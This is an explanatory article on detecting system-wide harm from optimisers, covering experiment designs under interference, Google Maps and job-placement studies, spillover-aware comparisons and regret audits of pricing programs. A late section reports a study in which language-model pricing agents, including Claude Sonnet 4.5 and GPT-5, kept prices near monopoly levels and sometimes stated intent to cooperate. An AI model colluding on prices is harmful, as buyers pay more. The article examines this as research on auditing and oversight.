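|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 30 | 30 |
| 25% | 28.75 | 30.75 | 30.25 |
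| 50% | 29.5 | 31.5 | 30.5 |
| 75% | 30.25 | 32.25 | 30.75 |
| 100% | 31 | – | 31 |

If a firm gives the app to half the drivers, users' trips will take 29.5 minutes and non-users' trips 31.5. The firm will report that the app saves 2 minutes, and a larger test would only make it more confident in that figure. But when every driver has the app, trips take a minute longer than when nobody has it. Tracking the city's average trip time during a small trial would hardly help, because at 1% adoption the average rises by 0.6 seconds.

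### Direct effect, spillover and total effect

*Interference* means that one participant's treatment changes another participant's outcome. Let $z_i = 1$ if driver $i$ has the app and 0 otherwise. An ordinary A/B test assumes that driver $i$'s travel time depends only on $z_i$. With interference, it can depend on the whole list $z_1, \dots, z_n$. In this example, it depends only on $z_i$ and the adoption rate $p$, so we need just two curves, $Y_1(p)$ for a user's travel time and $Y_0(p)$ for a non-user's.

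The *direct effect* is the difference the app makes to one driver while adoption stays the same:

$$Y_1(p) - Y_0(p) = -2.$$

The *spillover* is the difference that other people's use makes to a driver without the app:

$$Y_0(p) - Y_0(0) = 3p.$$

The *total effect* compares full deployment with none, and it is the sum of the direct effect and the spillover at full adoption:

$$Y_1(1) - Y_0(0) = \left[Y_1(1) - Y_0(1)\right] + \left[Y_0(1) - Y_0(0)\right] = -2 + 3 = 1.$$

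An A/B test estimates only the direct effect, because the spillover slows users and non-users equally and so cancels out of the comparison. That estimate helps a driver decide whether to install the app, but a city deciding whether to allow it needs the total effect. The harm margin should apply to the total effect too.

A city can't have full adoption and no adoption at once, so an experimenter has to create the two conditions in different places or at different times.

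### Bias in marketplace experiments

Most of the evidence on how far ordinary tests go wrong comes from online marketplaces, where users compete for the same goods and customers. *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) describes two common tests, one that randomises customers and one that randomises listings. If treated customers buy more, they leave less for untreated customers. If treated listings become more attractive, they draw customers away from untreated listings. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) describes this as a shift of bookings between the groups. Suppose the two groups have the same number of listings, and a new photo layout moves 10 bookings from the untreated group to the treated group. The test shows a gap of 20 bookings, although the total hasn't changed.

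Several firms have measured the resulting error. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020) cites Blake and Coey's finding that the ordinary estimate exaggerated the effect of an eBay marketing email about twofold. At LinkedIn, *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) reports "one to two times overestimation" as typical when experimenters ignore interference. It proposes splitting each advertising campaign's budget in two, with one part paying for ads shown to treated users and the other for ads shown to untreated users.

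Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, tested a higher host fee on Airbnb with two experiments run side by side. They grouped listings into clusters. In a random quarter of the clusters, they randomised the fee separately for each listing. In the rest, they randomised it by cluster, so all listings in a cluster had the same fee. The listing-by-listing test estimated that the higher fee reduced bookings by 0.345 per listing. Randomising whole clusters removed 19.76% of that estimate, leaving about 0.28. The error in the listing-by-listing estimate is probably larger than this, since listings in different clusters still compete.

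These errors exaggerate an effect without reversing it. Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023), in *Price Experimentation and Interference*, show that a test of prices can also get the sign wrong. Suppose a pricing tool advises holiday landlords to cut their nightly price from $110 to $100:

| Prices | Bookings per listing | Revenue per listing |
|---|---|---|
| All at $110 | 9.5 | $1,045 |
| Half cut, listings still at $110 | 8 | $880 |
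| Half cut, listings now at $100 | 11.5 | $1,150 |
| All at $100 | 10 | $1,000 |

In a test on half the listings, the tool appears to raise revenue by $270 per listing, but when every landlord follows its advice, revenue falls by $45. Guests pay less, so the tool counts as harming the system only if the chosen outcome excludes them.

For small price changes, Johari and colleagues derive the gap between the true effect and the test's estimate:

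$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{1-q}\frac{\partial T_0}{\partial x_1} + \frac{1}{q}\frac{\partial T_1}{\partial x_0}.$$

Here $q$ is the share of listings treated, $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the results of the untreated and treated groups, and $x_0$ and $x_1$ are their prices. Each term is the effect of one group's price on the other group's result, so the bias is zero if neither group affects the other. With an equal split the two terms are symmetric, which an analyst can use to correct the estimate.

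In Johari and colleagues' model, a price cut that loses money in the test really does lose money, but one that appears to make money may actually lose it. They then fitted the model to published estimates for Airbnb in major US cities and found that a test on listings could get the sign of the effect wrong in every market.

The LinkedIn paper, by contrast, reports no change of sign up to the time of writing. The choice of metric may explain part of the difference. In the table, bookings rise whether half or all of the landlords cut their prices, so the test gets the direction of the effect right, though it exaggerates the gain. The effect on revenue changes sign because revenue also reflects the lower price. An evaluator should be most suspicious of an ordinary test when participants compete for a fixed total and the metric includes a cost that they all bear at full deployment.

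### Randomising whole cities or markets

One way to recover the total effect is to give the app to everyone in some cities and to nobody in others. If cities don't affect one another, the average difference between the two groups of cities estimates the total effect, which is 1 minute in the example.

That assumption often fails, because people and goods cross boundaries. Suppose a test gives the app to everyone in one district and to nobody in the next, and a fifth of the cars on each district's roads come from the other. Then 80% of the cars on the first district's roads use the app, as do 20% of those on the second's. The average trip across all cars takes 30.8 minutes in the first district and 30.2 in the second, so the measured harm is 0.6 minutes instead of 1. If the evaluator counts only residents driving in their own district, the averages are 30.4 and 30.6, and the app appears to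 help. Measuring everyone on the road therefore protects against mistaking harm for benefit, although the cars that cross between districts still make the harm look smaller.

Larger clusters reduce spillover between the groups being compared, but they also leave fewer clusters, which makes the test less precise. Suppose 10 cities get the app and 10 don't, and average travel times vary between cities with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 1.9 minutes either side of the estimate, which is too wide to detect a 1-minute harm. An ordinary test that randomises 100,000 individual drivers, whose trip times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, would have an interval of only 0.12 minutes either side, but the estimate would be biased because drivers affect one another. Adjusting for each city's travel times before the test makes the city-level estimate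 much more precise. If that leaves a standard deviation of half a minute between cities, the interval for 20 cities shrinks to just under half a minute either side.

The right cluster boundaries depend on how the interference spreads. Holtz and colleagues checked whether Airbnb hosts were watching one another and found that in a month only 13.3% searched for specific dates in their own area. They concluded that the interference more likely came from competition for the same shoppers, so clusters should group the listings that a shopper would compare.

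Holtz and colleagues recommend clusters when sellers have to receive the treatment, when no central system matches buyers with sellers, and when the treatment's effects last. Airbnb guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book, which makes it hard to turn a treatment on and off. Clusters also suit a navigation app if the evaluator has many separate cities and can leave some without it.

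### Switching the treatment on and off

An evaluator with only one city can compare it with itself in a *switchback* experiment, where the whole city repeatedly alternates between periods with and without the treatment. Since every driver is in the same condition at any moment, there is no untreated group for the treated drivers to harm. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) describes how agricultural researchers used the method in the 1930s to compare diets for dairy cows.

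The method assumes that the effect of one period fades before the experimenter measures the next. Hu and Wager give the example of a ride-hailing firm that compares two programs for sending out drivers. A greedy program always sends the nearest car, while a more careful one keeps cars near places where customers will soon need them. Just after a switch to the greedy program, it does unusually well because the careful program has left the cars well placed. After a switch back, the careful program starts with cars that the greedy one has left badly placed. A simple comparison can therefore severely underestimate the benefit of the careful program.

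The same *carryover* can hide harm. Suppose that when the city switches off the navigation app, half the drivers still take its routes from memory on the first day, and none do after that. If the experimenter alternates daily, trips average 31 minutes on days with the app and 30.5 on days without it, so the test measures only half the harm. Switching weekly and discarding the first day of each week reveals the full one-minute harm, but leaves only about 26 periods in six months instead of 182.

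This loss matters because a switchback's precision depends on how many times the experimenter assigns a condition, as *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains. That paper proposes running a series of switchbacks to find out how long the carryover lasts. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) shows that a long carryover favours fewer switches, while a large immediate effect favours more.

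Hu and Wager calculated how much carryover lengthens an experiment in systems where the influence of the past gradually fades. Halving the error requires an experiment four times as long without carryover, and eight times as long if carryover is present and uncorrected. Discarding the observations just after each switch, called a *burn-in*, brings the requirement back close to four times.

Switchbacks work best where the system reacts within minutes or hours and the evaluator has few separate markets. Their results apply only to conditions like those in the test. In Hu and Wager's example, an experiment in December 2025 estimates the effect for that month, with its holidays and weather, and applying that estimate to July requires further assumptions.

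### Google's experiment in ten cities

Google used a switchback to test a change to Google Maps in ten large US cities. The study appeared in *Nature Cities* in 2026, and *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), Google's own account, describes its design. In each city, researchers chose about 100 road segments with a history of congestion. On treatment days, the app steered drivers away from those segments when another route of a similar kind took about as long. On control days, it gave its usual recommendations. Treatment and control days alternated for six months, and the change altered under 2% of the observed trips.

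Speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2%, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5–1%. Across all the affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at rush hour. A 0.35% rise in speed would save about six seconds on a 30-minute trip taken entirely on affected roads.

Diverting a small share of cars from a crowded road can noticeably reduce delay. On the fourth-power curve that traffic engineers often use, removing 2% of the cars cuts the delay by about 8%. This may be why the largest gains came where the researchers targeted highways. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), which quotes the news site SFGate, reports that speeds on these highways rose by about 4.6% in cities like Los Angeles.

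The experiment is good evidence, from real drivers on real roads, that ordinary app recommendations leave room for improvement, as theory predicts. The study also measured the roads that absorbed the extra cars and found no equal loss there to offset the gain on the targeted segments.

The study can't show whether Google Maps makes traffic worse than having no app, because drivers had a version of Google Maps on both kinds of day. To find out, Google would have had to switch the app off across whole cities, and many drivers would then have used a rival app.

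Arora and Kreidieh say that the gains "benefit all road users", but the averages they report don't establish that, and speeds don't measure the noise and danger for people who live on streets that take diverted traffic. The researchers chose the cities partly for their level of congestion, so the same change might do less elsewhere. Because they altered so few trips, the results can't show how much more diversion the side roads could take.

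The size of the environmental benefit is also unclear. Arora and Kreidieh describe potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city each year. SFGate put the saving at about 1,000 metric tons a year, roughly what 200 vehicles emit.

### Randomising the share treated

City-wide and switchback tests usually compare treating everyone with treating no one. A city that already has some app users may also want to know at what adoption rate harm begins, and whom it affects. The experimenter can learn both from a *two-stage* experiment, which first randomly assigns each market a share of people to treat, then randomly chooses which people in that market to treat. In the navigation example, this would measure the outcomes in both the user's and the non-user's columns of the first table.

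In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crepon, Duflo and colleagues used this design to test job-search help for young graduates in France. Private agencies offered intensive counselling and earned up to €2,100 for each person they placed in a lasting job. To test whether counselled graduates would take jobs from others, the researchers randomly set the share of eligible job seekers who got an offer at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% in each of 235 local labour markets, then randomly chose who would get one. Nearly 30,000 people took part.

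J-PAL's *job placement and displacement*, a 2013 briefing from a research network that runs randomised trials of social policy, reports that graduates who got an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job after eight months than graduates in the same area who did not. In an ordinary trial, this would have been the only comparison, and the programme would have looked successful. But the graduates without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than graduates in areas with no programme. Those who got an offer were therefore only 0.4 points ahead of graduates in areas with no programme, a difference that chance could explain.

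In the most competitive job markets, people without an offer were 7.7 points worse off than their counterparts in untouched areas. After 12 months, the treated graduates no longer had any advantage over their untreated neighbours. Only 35% of those who received an offer enrolled, so many people in the treated group faced stiffer competition without getting any help.

Displacement clearly mattered, but its total size is less certain. Taken literally, J-PAL's averages imply that in an area where half the graduates got an offer, employment among all of them fell by about 0.85 percentage points. In a preliminary analysis in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) estimated that the programme led to about twice as many jobs as it displaced. The published paper concludes that the programme had very little net benefit.

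The design assumes that markets don't affect one another, and the usual analysis also assumes that the share of people treated matters but not which people are treated. The researchers asked whether they had defined the market correctly. Graduates may compete with older or less educated workers whom the study didn't follow. If 1,000 counselled graduates took 25 jobs from a pool of 100,000 other workers, employment in the pool would fall by 0.025 percentage points, far too little to detect. A study can therefore find no spillover even when every job gained was taken from someone else.

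Two-stage tests also need many markets. The French researchers sorted theirs into 47 groups of five similar areas and gave each area in a group a different share. The simplest estimate of the total effect compares the 47 areas at 100% with the 47 at 0% and leaves out the other 141. If the researchers had assigned half of all the areas to 100% and half to 0%, the confidence interval would have been more than a third narrower. An evaluator who needs only the total effect should therefore randomise whole markets. The two-stage design is worth using when the decision is how widely to allow an optimiser, or when harm to non-users would count against the optimiser regardless of the average effect.

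### Effects slower than the test

Even a well-run switchback can miss harm that builds up over months. If lighter traffic leads people to drive more often or move further from work, the extra traffic will slow treatment and control days equally, so comparing them won't reveal it. Hu and Wager's method explicitly excludes effects that accumulate or persist, and a burn-in of a few days can't remove them.

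Alexandre Bayen, who co-wrote the Google study and the earlier research on side streets in Los Angeles, told SFGate that extra driving could undo the gains if drivers noticed them. He said this was why the researchers "only operated at the margin". Keeping the gains small may well have prevented extra driving, but alternating versions daily could not have tested whether it did. An evaluator would need to leave some cities on the old version for a year or more and compare how much people drive there and in cities with the new one.

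Software that learns from its users creates a similar problem. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) concludes from a large field experiment that standard A/B tests, which usually measure short-term responses, miss what happens when both users and the system react. Interference can also pass through the training data. Johari and colleagues cite work on recommendation programs that learn from treated and untreated users together, where the shared data could reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Putting the two groups in separate cities doesn't solve this if one model learns from all the cities, so the experimenter also has to keep each group's training data separate.

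### People who never chose to take part

Every design that measures spillover exposes people who can't opt out. A driver who doesn't use Google Maps shares the road with those it redirects, and a French graduate who isn't offered a counsellor competes for jobs with those who have one. SFGate asked Google whether it had told the city authorities or the rerouted drivers about its study. Google declined to comment, according to SFGate's report as quoted on Slashdot.

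Firms can reply that they routinely change their software for whole cities without an experiment. A test need not expose people to more risk than an ordinary release, and it can reveal harm that would otherwise go unnoticed. This is a good argument for running such experiments, especially when drivers risk no more than being sent on a different route of similar length, but it is a much weaker argument for keeping them secret. Drivers might behave differently if they knew which days were treatment days, but a firm can announce a study without publishing its schedule.

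The experiment can't depend on every resident's consent, because one refusal would stop it for the entire city. A city government can at least decide on behalf of the people exposed. It could require the firm to publish the plan in advance, report results separately for the streets that receive extra traffic, and stop if harm exceeds the agreed margin. It could also require the firm to raise adoption in steps. In the navigation example, the average trip lengthens by only 15 seconds at 25% adoption, so the city could learn the direction of the effect before the average delay reached the full minute.

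## Finding system harm in records

A city, a regulator or a tenants' group usually can't run an experiment on someone else's optimiser, so they have to work from records such as traffic counts, posted prices and passenger numbers. Some methods need only public records like these, while others need the firm's logs, its working program, or the program's written reasoning.

### Dating a change in behaviour

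Outsiders often don't know when a firm started using an optimiser, because few firms announce which software they use. A *break test* estimates the date from changes in the firm's behaviour. Suppose a shop changed its prices about four times a week for a year, and then about nine times a week. The analyst splits the record at every possible week, calculates the average before and after each split, and picks the week where the two averages fit the data best.

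Searching through so many dates makes a chance finding more likely. If the analyst knew the date beforehand, a gap of about two standard errors would be significant at the usual 5% level. After a search of the whole record, the gap has to be about three standard errors.

The test also assumes that nothing else changed the behaviour. A jump in wholesale costs can make every shop reprice more often, so it helps to check several behaviours for breaks. The German petrol study required sudden shifts in two out of three. If each behaviour had a 5% chance of a false break and the three were independent, only about 0.7% of stations without the software would pass the test by chance. The breaks may not be independent, though, because a new manager could change all three behaviours at once.

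Spillovers cause a more awkward error. When one shop installs software that reprices every hour, its neighbour may start repricing more often by hand. The neighbour's record then contains a real break, and the test wrongly labels the neighbour an adopter. A break in behaviour also doesn't show when the harm began, since harm may build up slowly and leave no break.

### Comparing places that adopted at different times

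Once an evaluator knows the dates, they can compare places. Suppose bus rides per resident rise from 50 to 56 in a city that gets a new app, and from 40 to 42 in a city that doesn't. The *difference-in-differences* estimate of the app's effect is 6 − 2 = 4 rides per resident. It assumes that both cities would have gained the same number of rides per resident without the app. Nobody can observe that, but the evaluator can check whether ridership changed by similar amounts in the two cities in earlier years.

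Many optimisers are introduced in some places earlier than in others, so places still without the optimiser can serve as a comparison for places that already have it. New York launched live bus tracking one borough at a time from 2011, and *The impact of real-time information on bus ridership in New York City* treats the launch as a natural experiment.

Using a city that already has an app as the comparison for one that gets it later can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the app raises rides per resident by 3 every year it operates. City A gets it in 2012 and City B in 2014. In 2014 rides per resident rise by 3 in both cities, so an analyst who used A as the comparison for B would conclude that the app did nothing.

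All these comparisons assume that adoption in one place doesn't affect other places. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) separates two errors that arise when it does. First, the comparison places no longer show what would have happened without the optimiser. Second, the adopters' results mix the effect of their own adoption with the effect of their neighbours'.

Take a routing app that several towns adopt. In each of them, the app itself shortens the average trip by 1 minute, but cars diverted from the other adopting towns lengthen it by 2. Nearby towns without the app receive diverted cars too, and their trips get 1.5 minutes longer. The comparison gives

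$$(-1 + 2) - 1.5 = -0.5.$$

The app appears to save half a minute, although trips have become longer in every town.

*Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) separates the spillover from the direct effect of a place's own adoption, which it calls the *switching effect*. In the example, the switching effect is −1 minute and the spillover is +2 minutes. Measuring both requires some places that never adopted but differed in their exposure to the spillover. Looking only at adopters doesn't avoid spillovers, because adopters also affect one another (*Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, 2026).

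The simplest protection is to choose comparison towns too far away to receive the diverted cars, but distant towns are more likely to differ in other ways. If the app spreads nationwide in a few months, no unaffected towns remain for comparison. The analyst then has to forecast each town's traffic from its own past, and any later shock will look like an effect of the app.

### Live transit times in Google Maps

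Google Maps began showing live bus and train times in June 2011, according to Streetsblog USA's *Google Shows That When Transit Agencies Free Their Data, Riders Win* (2011). eWeek's *Google Maps Rolls Out Public Transit Tracker* lists the first cities as Boston, Portland, San Diego, San Francisco, Madrid and Turin. Other agencies joined over several years. Google's *Mind the (g)app for real-time transit information* (2015) reported more than 100 partners and announced over 25 more, some in Chicago and Seattle.

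Jerch, La Nauze and Peng (2026), in *Navigating Change*, used these uneven dates to study 128 US transit systems. The University of Queensland's *Google maps and public transport use* (2022), an early description of the project, calls the planned design an *event study*, which lines up each city's record by years before or after live times arrived rather than by calendar year.

Three years after the roll-out, ridership per person was 14% higher. For a system with 40 rides a year per resident, that would be between five and six extra rides. Commuting surveys showed the same pattern, and commuters had moved away from cars. Jerch and colleagues call the evidence for better air quality only suggestive.

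Here the optimiser's own results and the wider system seem to have improved together. A driver who takes a faster road uses space that others want, while a passenger who catches a half-empty bus delays almost nobody and may free up road space. The result could differ in a city where the buses are already full.

Agencies can supply live times only after fitting trackers to their vehicles, and an agency that does so may be improving its service in other ways that could explain the effect. Two findings make this explanation less likely. Live tracking in other navigation apps had much smaller effects, although those apps depend on trackers too. The effect of Google Maps was also largest in highly complex transit systems, where help with planning is most useful. Neither finding is conclusive, since the other apps may have had fewer users.

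Spillovers are a smaller problem here than in the routing example, because transit systems in cities as far apart as Boston and San Diego don't compete for passengers. Two systems in the same metropolitan area could take passengers from each other, but the move away from cars suggests this doesn't explain the whole increase. Emptier roads may have attracted new drivers, so car traffic could have fallen by less than the commuting surveys imply.

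Other studies have found smaller changes. Henriquez-Jara, Arriagada and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of a real-time public transport information app on travel behaviour*, asked users of Red, Chile's national bus app, how they would have made their latest trip without it. About one in ten had switched to a different kind of transport. Buses gained three passengers for every two they lost, and the app raised demand for public transport by 1.1%. In simulations based on these answers, the app had a 99% probability of reducing total vehicle distance and an 88% probability of reducing carbon dioxide emissions. Unlike ridership records, these figures depend on people knowing what they would have done without the app.

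The National Academies describe studies in Tampa and Atlanta that found no substantial change in transit use. But those studies didn't consider completely new riders, so they could have missed people who gave up driving. The direction of the effect therefore seems more certain than its size, and it would be risky to forecast 14% for another app or country.

### Measures of a whole population

Some harms appear only in the pattern across many people or firms. The Italian traffic simulations measured route diversity as the number of road segments that cars used, which an outsider can't calculate without traffic data. *A Computational Framework for Quantifying Route Diversification in Road Networks* (Cornacchia, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that needs only a road map. For each trip, it counts up to ten routes that are at most 30% slower than the fastest, then multiplies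 the count by one minus their average overlap. A trip with four such routes that overlap by 25% on average scores 3.

Among 56 cities, Tokyo had the highest typical score, at 8.7, and Mumbai the lowest, at 5.3. Rome scored 6.4, partly because so many routes use its ring road. This may help explain why routing services did worse there than in Florence or Milan.

Cornacchia and colleagues also collected real travel times and labelled the worst 5% of trips as congested. About 12.5% of trips with a score near 0 were congested, compared with 2.2% of trips with a score near 10. They found no relationship in ordinary traffic. The score counts the routes that exist, regardless of which ones drivers take. If an app sent everyone down one of ten good routes, the score would stay at its maximum, so an evaluator still needs traffic counts to detect the crowding.

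The *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for incomes, can show whether harm falls on a few people or many. Sort $n$ streets from least to most harmed, and let $x_i$ be the harm on street $i$. Then

$$G = \frac{\sum_i (2i - n - 1)\,x_i}{n \sum_i x_i}.$$

Suppose a routing app adds 2, 4, 6, 8 and 80 hours of delay a day on five streets. The coefficient is

$$G = \frac{(-4)(2) + (-2)(4) + (0)(6) + (2)(8) + (4)(80)}{5 \times 100} = 0.64.$$

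An even split of 20 hours per street would give 0. If all 100 hours fell on one street, the result would be 0.8, and this figure would approach 1 as the number of streets grew.

The coefficient does not measure the amount of harm. If the city removed all the delay from the four less affected streets, total delay would fall from 100 hours to 80 and nobody would be worse off, yet the coefficient would rise from 0.64 to 0.8. An evaluator should therefore always report the coefficient with the total. The coefficient is also unsuitable when some streets gain and others lose, because gains and losses can cancel in the denominator.

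A common measure of market concentration is the *Herfindahl index*, the sum of the squared market shares. Ten shops with equal shares give an index of 0.10. If seven of them use the same pricing program and the evaluator counts them as one decision-maker, the index becomes 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. An index of 0.52 may be too high if each shop sets its own limits on the program, but 0.10 is too low if the program makes the decisions.

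*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the counting rule matters in auctions on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Grouping 40 bidding identities under the 23 operators behind them raised the index by 247.5%.

Correlation can reveal links between actors who look independent, if the analyst first accounts for the causes they share. For example, rents in two buildings rise together every summer because more people move house then. If the rents still rise and fall together after the analyst adjusts for the season, local wages and costs, the landlords may share information or software.

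Xu and colleagues tried this on 60 bidding agents, built from 20 language models with three different prompts each. After they removed the effects of all six known features of each order, bids from two agents built on the same model had a correlation of 0.053, compared with 0.0001 for agents built on different models. When they removed the effects of only two features, the same-model correlation was 0.11, so about half of it came from the four features left out.

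Real markets contain more of these hidden common causes. In the Ethereum records, ordinary pairs of bidders were so correlated that a screen with a 5% false-alarm rate would have to ignore any correlation below a threshold of between 0.50 and 0.81. Collecting more days of data didn't lower that threshold.

### Regret audits of pricing programs

With access to a seller's logs, a regulator can ask a sharper question. A competing seller charges the price that earns it the most, given what its rivals charge. A colluding seller passes up profitable price cuts. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose measuring the profit that a seller has passed up, which they call *calibrated regret*:

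$$R = \max_{\sigma} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t) - c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t - c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big].$$

Here $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $c$ is the cost of one unit, and $x_t(p)$ is the amount the seller would sell at price $p$. The rule $\sigma$ replaces each price with another, for example "charge £9 whenever you charged £10". Regret is the average extra profit from the best such rule.

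Suppose a shop buys an item for £4, charges £10 nearly every day and sells 50 a day, for a profit of £300. At £9 it would have sold 70 a day and earned £350, so its regret is about £50 a day. In Calvano and colleagues' two-firm market, a firm charging the monopoly price would have a regret of at least 22% of its profit, because it could gain that much in one period by undercutting its rival.

The calculation holds rivals' prices fixed, so a seller can't justify a high price by saying that a cut would provoke retaliation. The seller has high regret whether pricing programs punish price cuts or merely fail to discover profitable ones, so the audit doesn't have to determine which is happening.

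A weaker test asks only whether one fixed price would have earned more throughout. Hartline and colleagues give an example in which a seller can recognise customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same price as its rival. No single price would have earned more, so the seller passes the weaker test. But replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would have raised its profit, and calibrated regret detects this. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the weaker test can miss high prices even when no seller has private information.

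For each round, the auditor needs the probability the program gave to every possible price, the price it posted, and the amount it sold, but not the source code or any data from rivals. To estimate sales at prices the program didn't choose, the method gives more weight to rare choices. If the program had a 10% chance of posting £9 and did so, those sales count ten times. The estimates are right on average only if the program sometimes tries every price, which a seller can arrange by adding a little randomness. With 15 possible prices and a 0.1% chance for each, the program would price at random in 1.5% of rounds.

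The regulator also chooses a target level of regret and a range of plausible costs. It calculates the seller's regret at whichever cost in the range gives the lowest figure, then adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice the target. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is within the target will almost certainly pass. A seller whose regret is at least twice the target at every cost in the range will almost certainly fail.

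The test can require a lot of data. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) restates the result and shows that halving the target requires about four times as many rounds. Suppose there are five possible prices, the least likely has a 5% chance each round, and the target is 5% of the highest price. At 95% confidence, the margin of error alone exceeds the pass mark until about 15 million rounds, so even a perfect seller would fail before then. If each customer is one round, a large online shop with a million customers a day could qualify in about two weeks, but a shop with 1,000 a day would need more than 40 years. The formula gives a cautious guarantee, and Hartline and colleagues list tests that need less data as a goal for future work.

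The 2025 version no longer requires sellers to try every price. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the highest regret consistent with the data. If the shop in the example sold 75 items a day on its few days at £8 and never tried £9, the auditor could assume it would have sold at most 75 a day at £9. The shop's regret could then be as high as £75 a day. The shop can pass by showing that even this figure is low, or by trying £9 to replace the assumption with data.

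A shop can pass the audit even if its prices are not competitive. If the auditor allows for a cost as high as £6.50, then at that cost charging £10 earns as much as charging £9 would, and the regret disappears. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness with Q-learning sellers. Their audit detected the high prices when it used a narrow, accurate cost range, but missed them when the range extended far above the true cost. They recommend that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry before relying on the result.

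Sellers can also pass by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less. A pass covers only the trading period tested. It also doesn't show that buyers pay a low price, since a shop with no competitors can have zero regret while charging the full monopoly price. Xu and colleagues show that testing one seller at a time can miss harm that comes from the relation between sellers.

Failing the test doesn't prove collusion either. The two sellers of the fly book would have failed badly, because almost any lower price would have earned them more. Hartline and colleagues accept this but argue that regulators can require sellers to pass, because some good pricing programs do pass.

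### Querying the program and reading its reasoning

A regulator that can query the pricing program directly may not need sales data. For example, an auditor with two trained programs from Calvano and colleagues' market can draw an arrow from each of the 225 possible pairs of prices to the pair that follows it.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) looks for signs of collusion in the shape of this diagram. One is how many situations lead directly to the prices where the programs settle, and another is whether many paths run through a single bottleneck. Both correlated strongly with the usual profit-based measure of collusion, and the auditor didn't need to know demand or the competitive price to calculate them.

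The method has been tried on Q-learning programs, whose diagrams are small. With 100 possible prices for each seller and a memory of two periods, a diagram would have to cover 100 million situations. Its shape may also be little help in working out why a program charges high prices, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found programs that returned to high prices after a disturbance without deterring price cuts.

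Language models can write out their reasoning before choosing a price, which provides another source of evidence. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether this reasoning helps detect high prices. They ran nine models in a two-seller market for 300 rounds at a time. A separate model extracted the causes each seller gave for its decisions, and statistical tests estimated which causes actually drove its prices. The accuracy score measures how well the stated causes match the estimated ones.

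| Model | Profit gain (0 = competition, 1 = monopoly) | Accuracy of stated reasoning (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 |

GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of its reasoning, but its prices were not competitive. It earned more than half of the extra profit available to a monopolist, and it also stayed above the competitive level in a market with three sellers.

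Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between profit and accuracy, which could easily be due to chance. The averages in the table give about +0.5 instead, but with only nine models, that could also be due to chance. Neither figure supports the idea that a regulator could find high prices by looking for inaccurate reasoning.

Reading the text for stated intentions worked better for some models. When the Claude models wrote that they meant to cooperate, they priced accordingly, so a regulator could have recognised the coordination from their words. A check for mismatches between words and prices would have missed it, because the two largely matched. Lee and Park conclude that regulators should rely mainly on prices. Their experiment used identical sellers and a few runs per model, and newer models may reason differently. But one model that describes its pricing accurately and still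 sets high prices is enough to show that accurate descriptions don't guarantee low prices.

### False alarms when real cases are rare

Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 local markets for harm from pricing software. The screen detects 80% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. What a flag means depends on how common harm is:

| Harmful markets | Harmful markets flagged | Harmless markets flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
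|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 50 | 1.6% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 100 in 1,000 | 80 | 45 | 64% |

If ten markets are harmful, about six in seven flags are false. A regulator who fined every flagged seller would punish mostly innocent ones, even though the screen wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless markets.

Checking many measures makes false alarms more likely. If an analyst checks 20 independent measures and raises an alarm when any crosses its 5% threshold, the chance of flagging a harmless market is 64%. The analyst should therefore choose the measures before looking at the records, or require much stronger evidence from each.

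A stricter threshold also reduces false alarms. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% but caught only half of the harmful markets, the screen would flag five harmful markets and about five harmless ones. Whether that is better depends on how serious it is to miss the other five harmful markets.

Another option is to run a second test on the flagged markets. If a regret audit had the same error rates as the screen and its errors were independent of the screen's, it would leave about 6.4 harmful markets and 2.5 harmless ones flagged, so 72% of those flags would be correct. But the errors may not be independent. An unnoticed rise in costs could trigger a price screen and also make a seller fail an audit that assumes the old costs, so the second test should use different data where possible.

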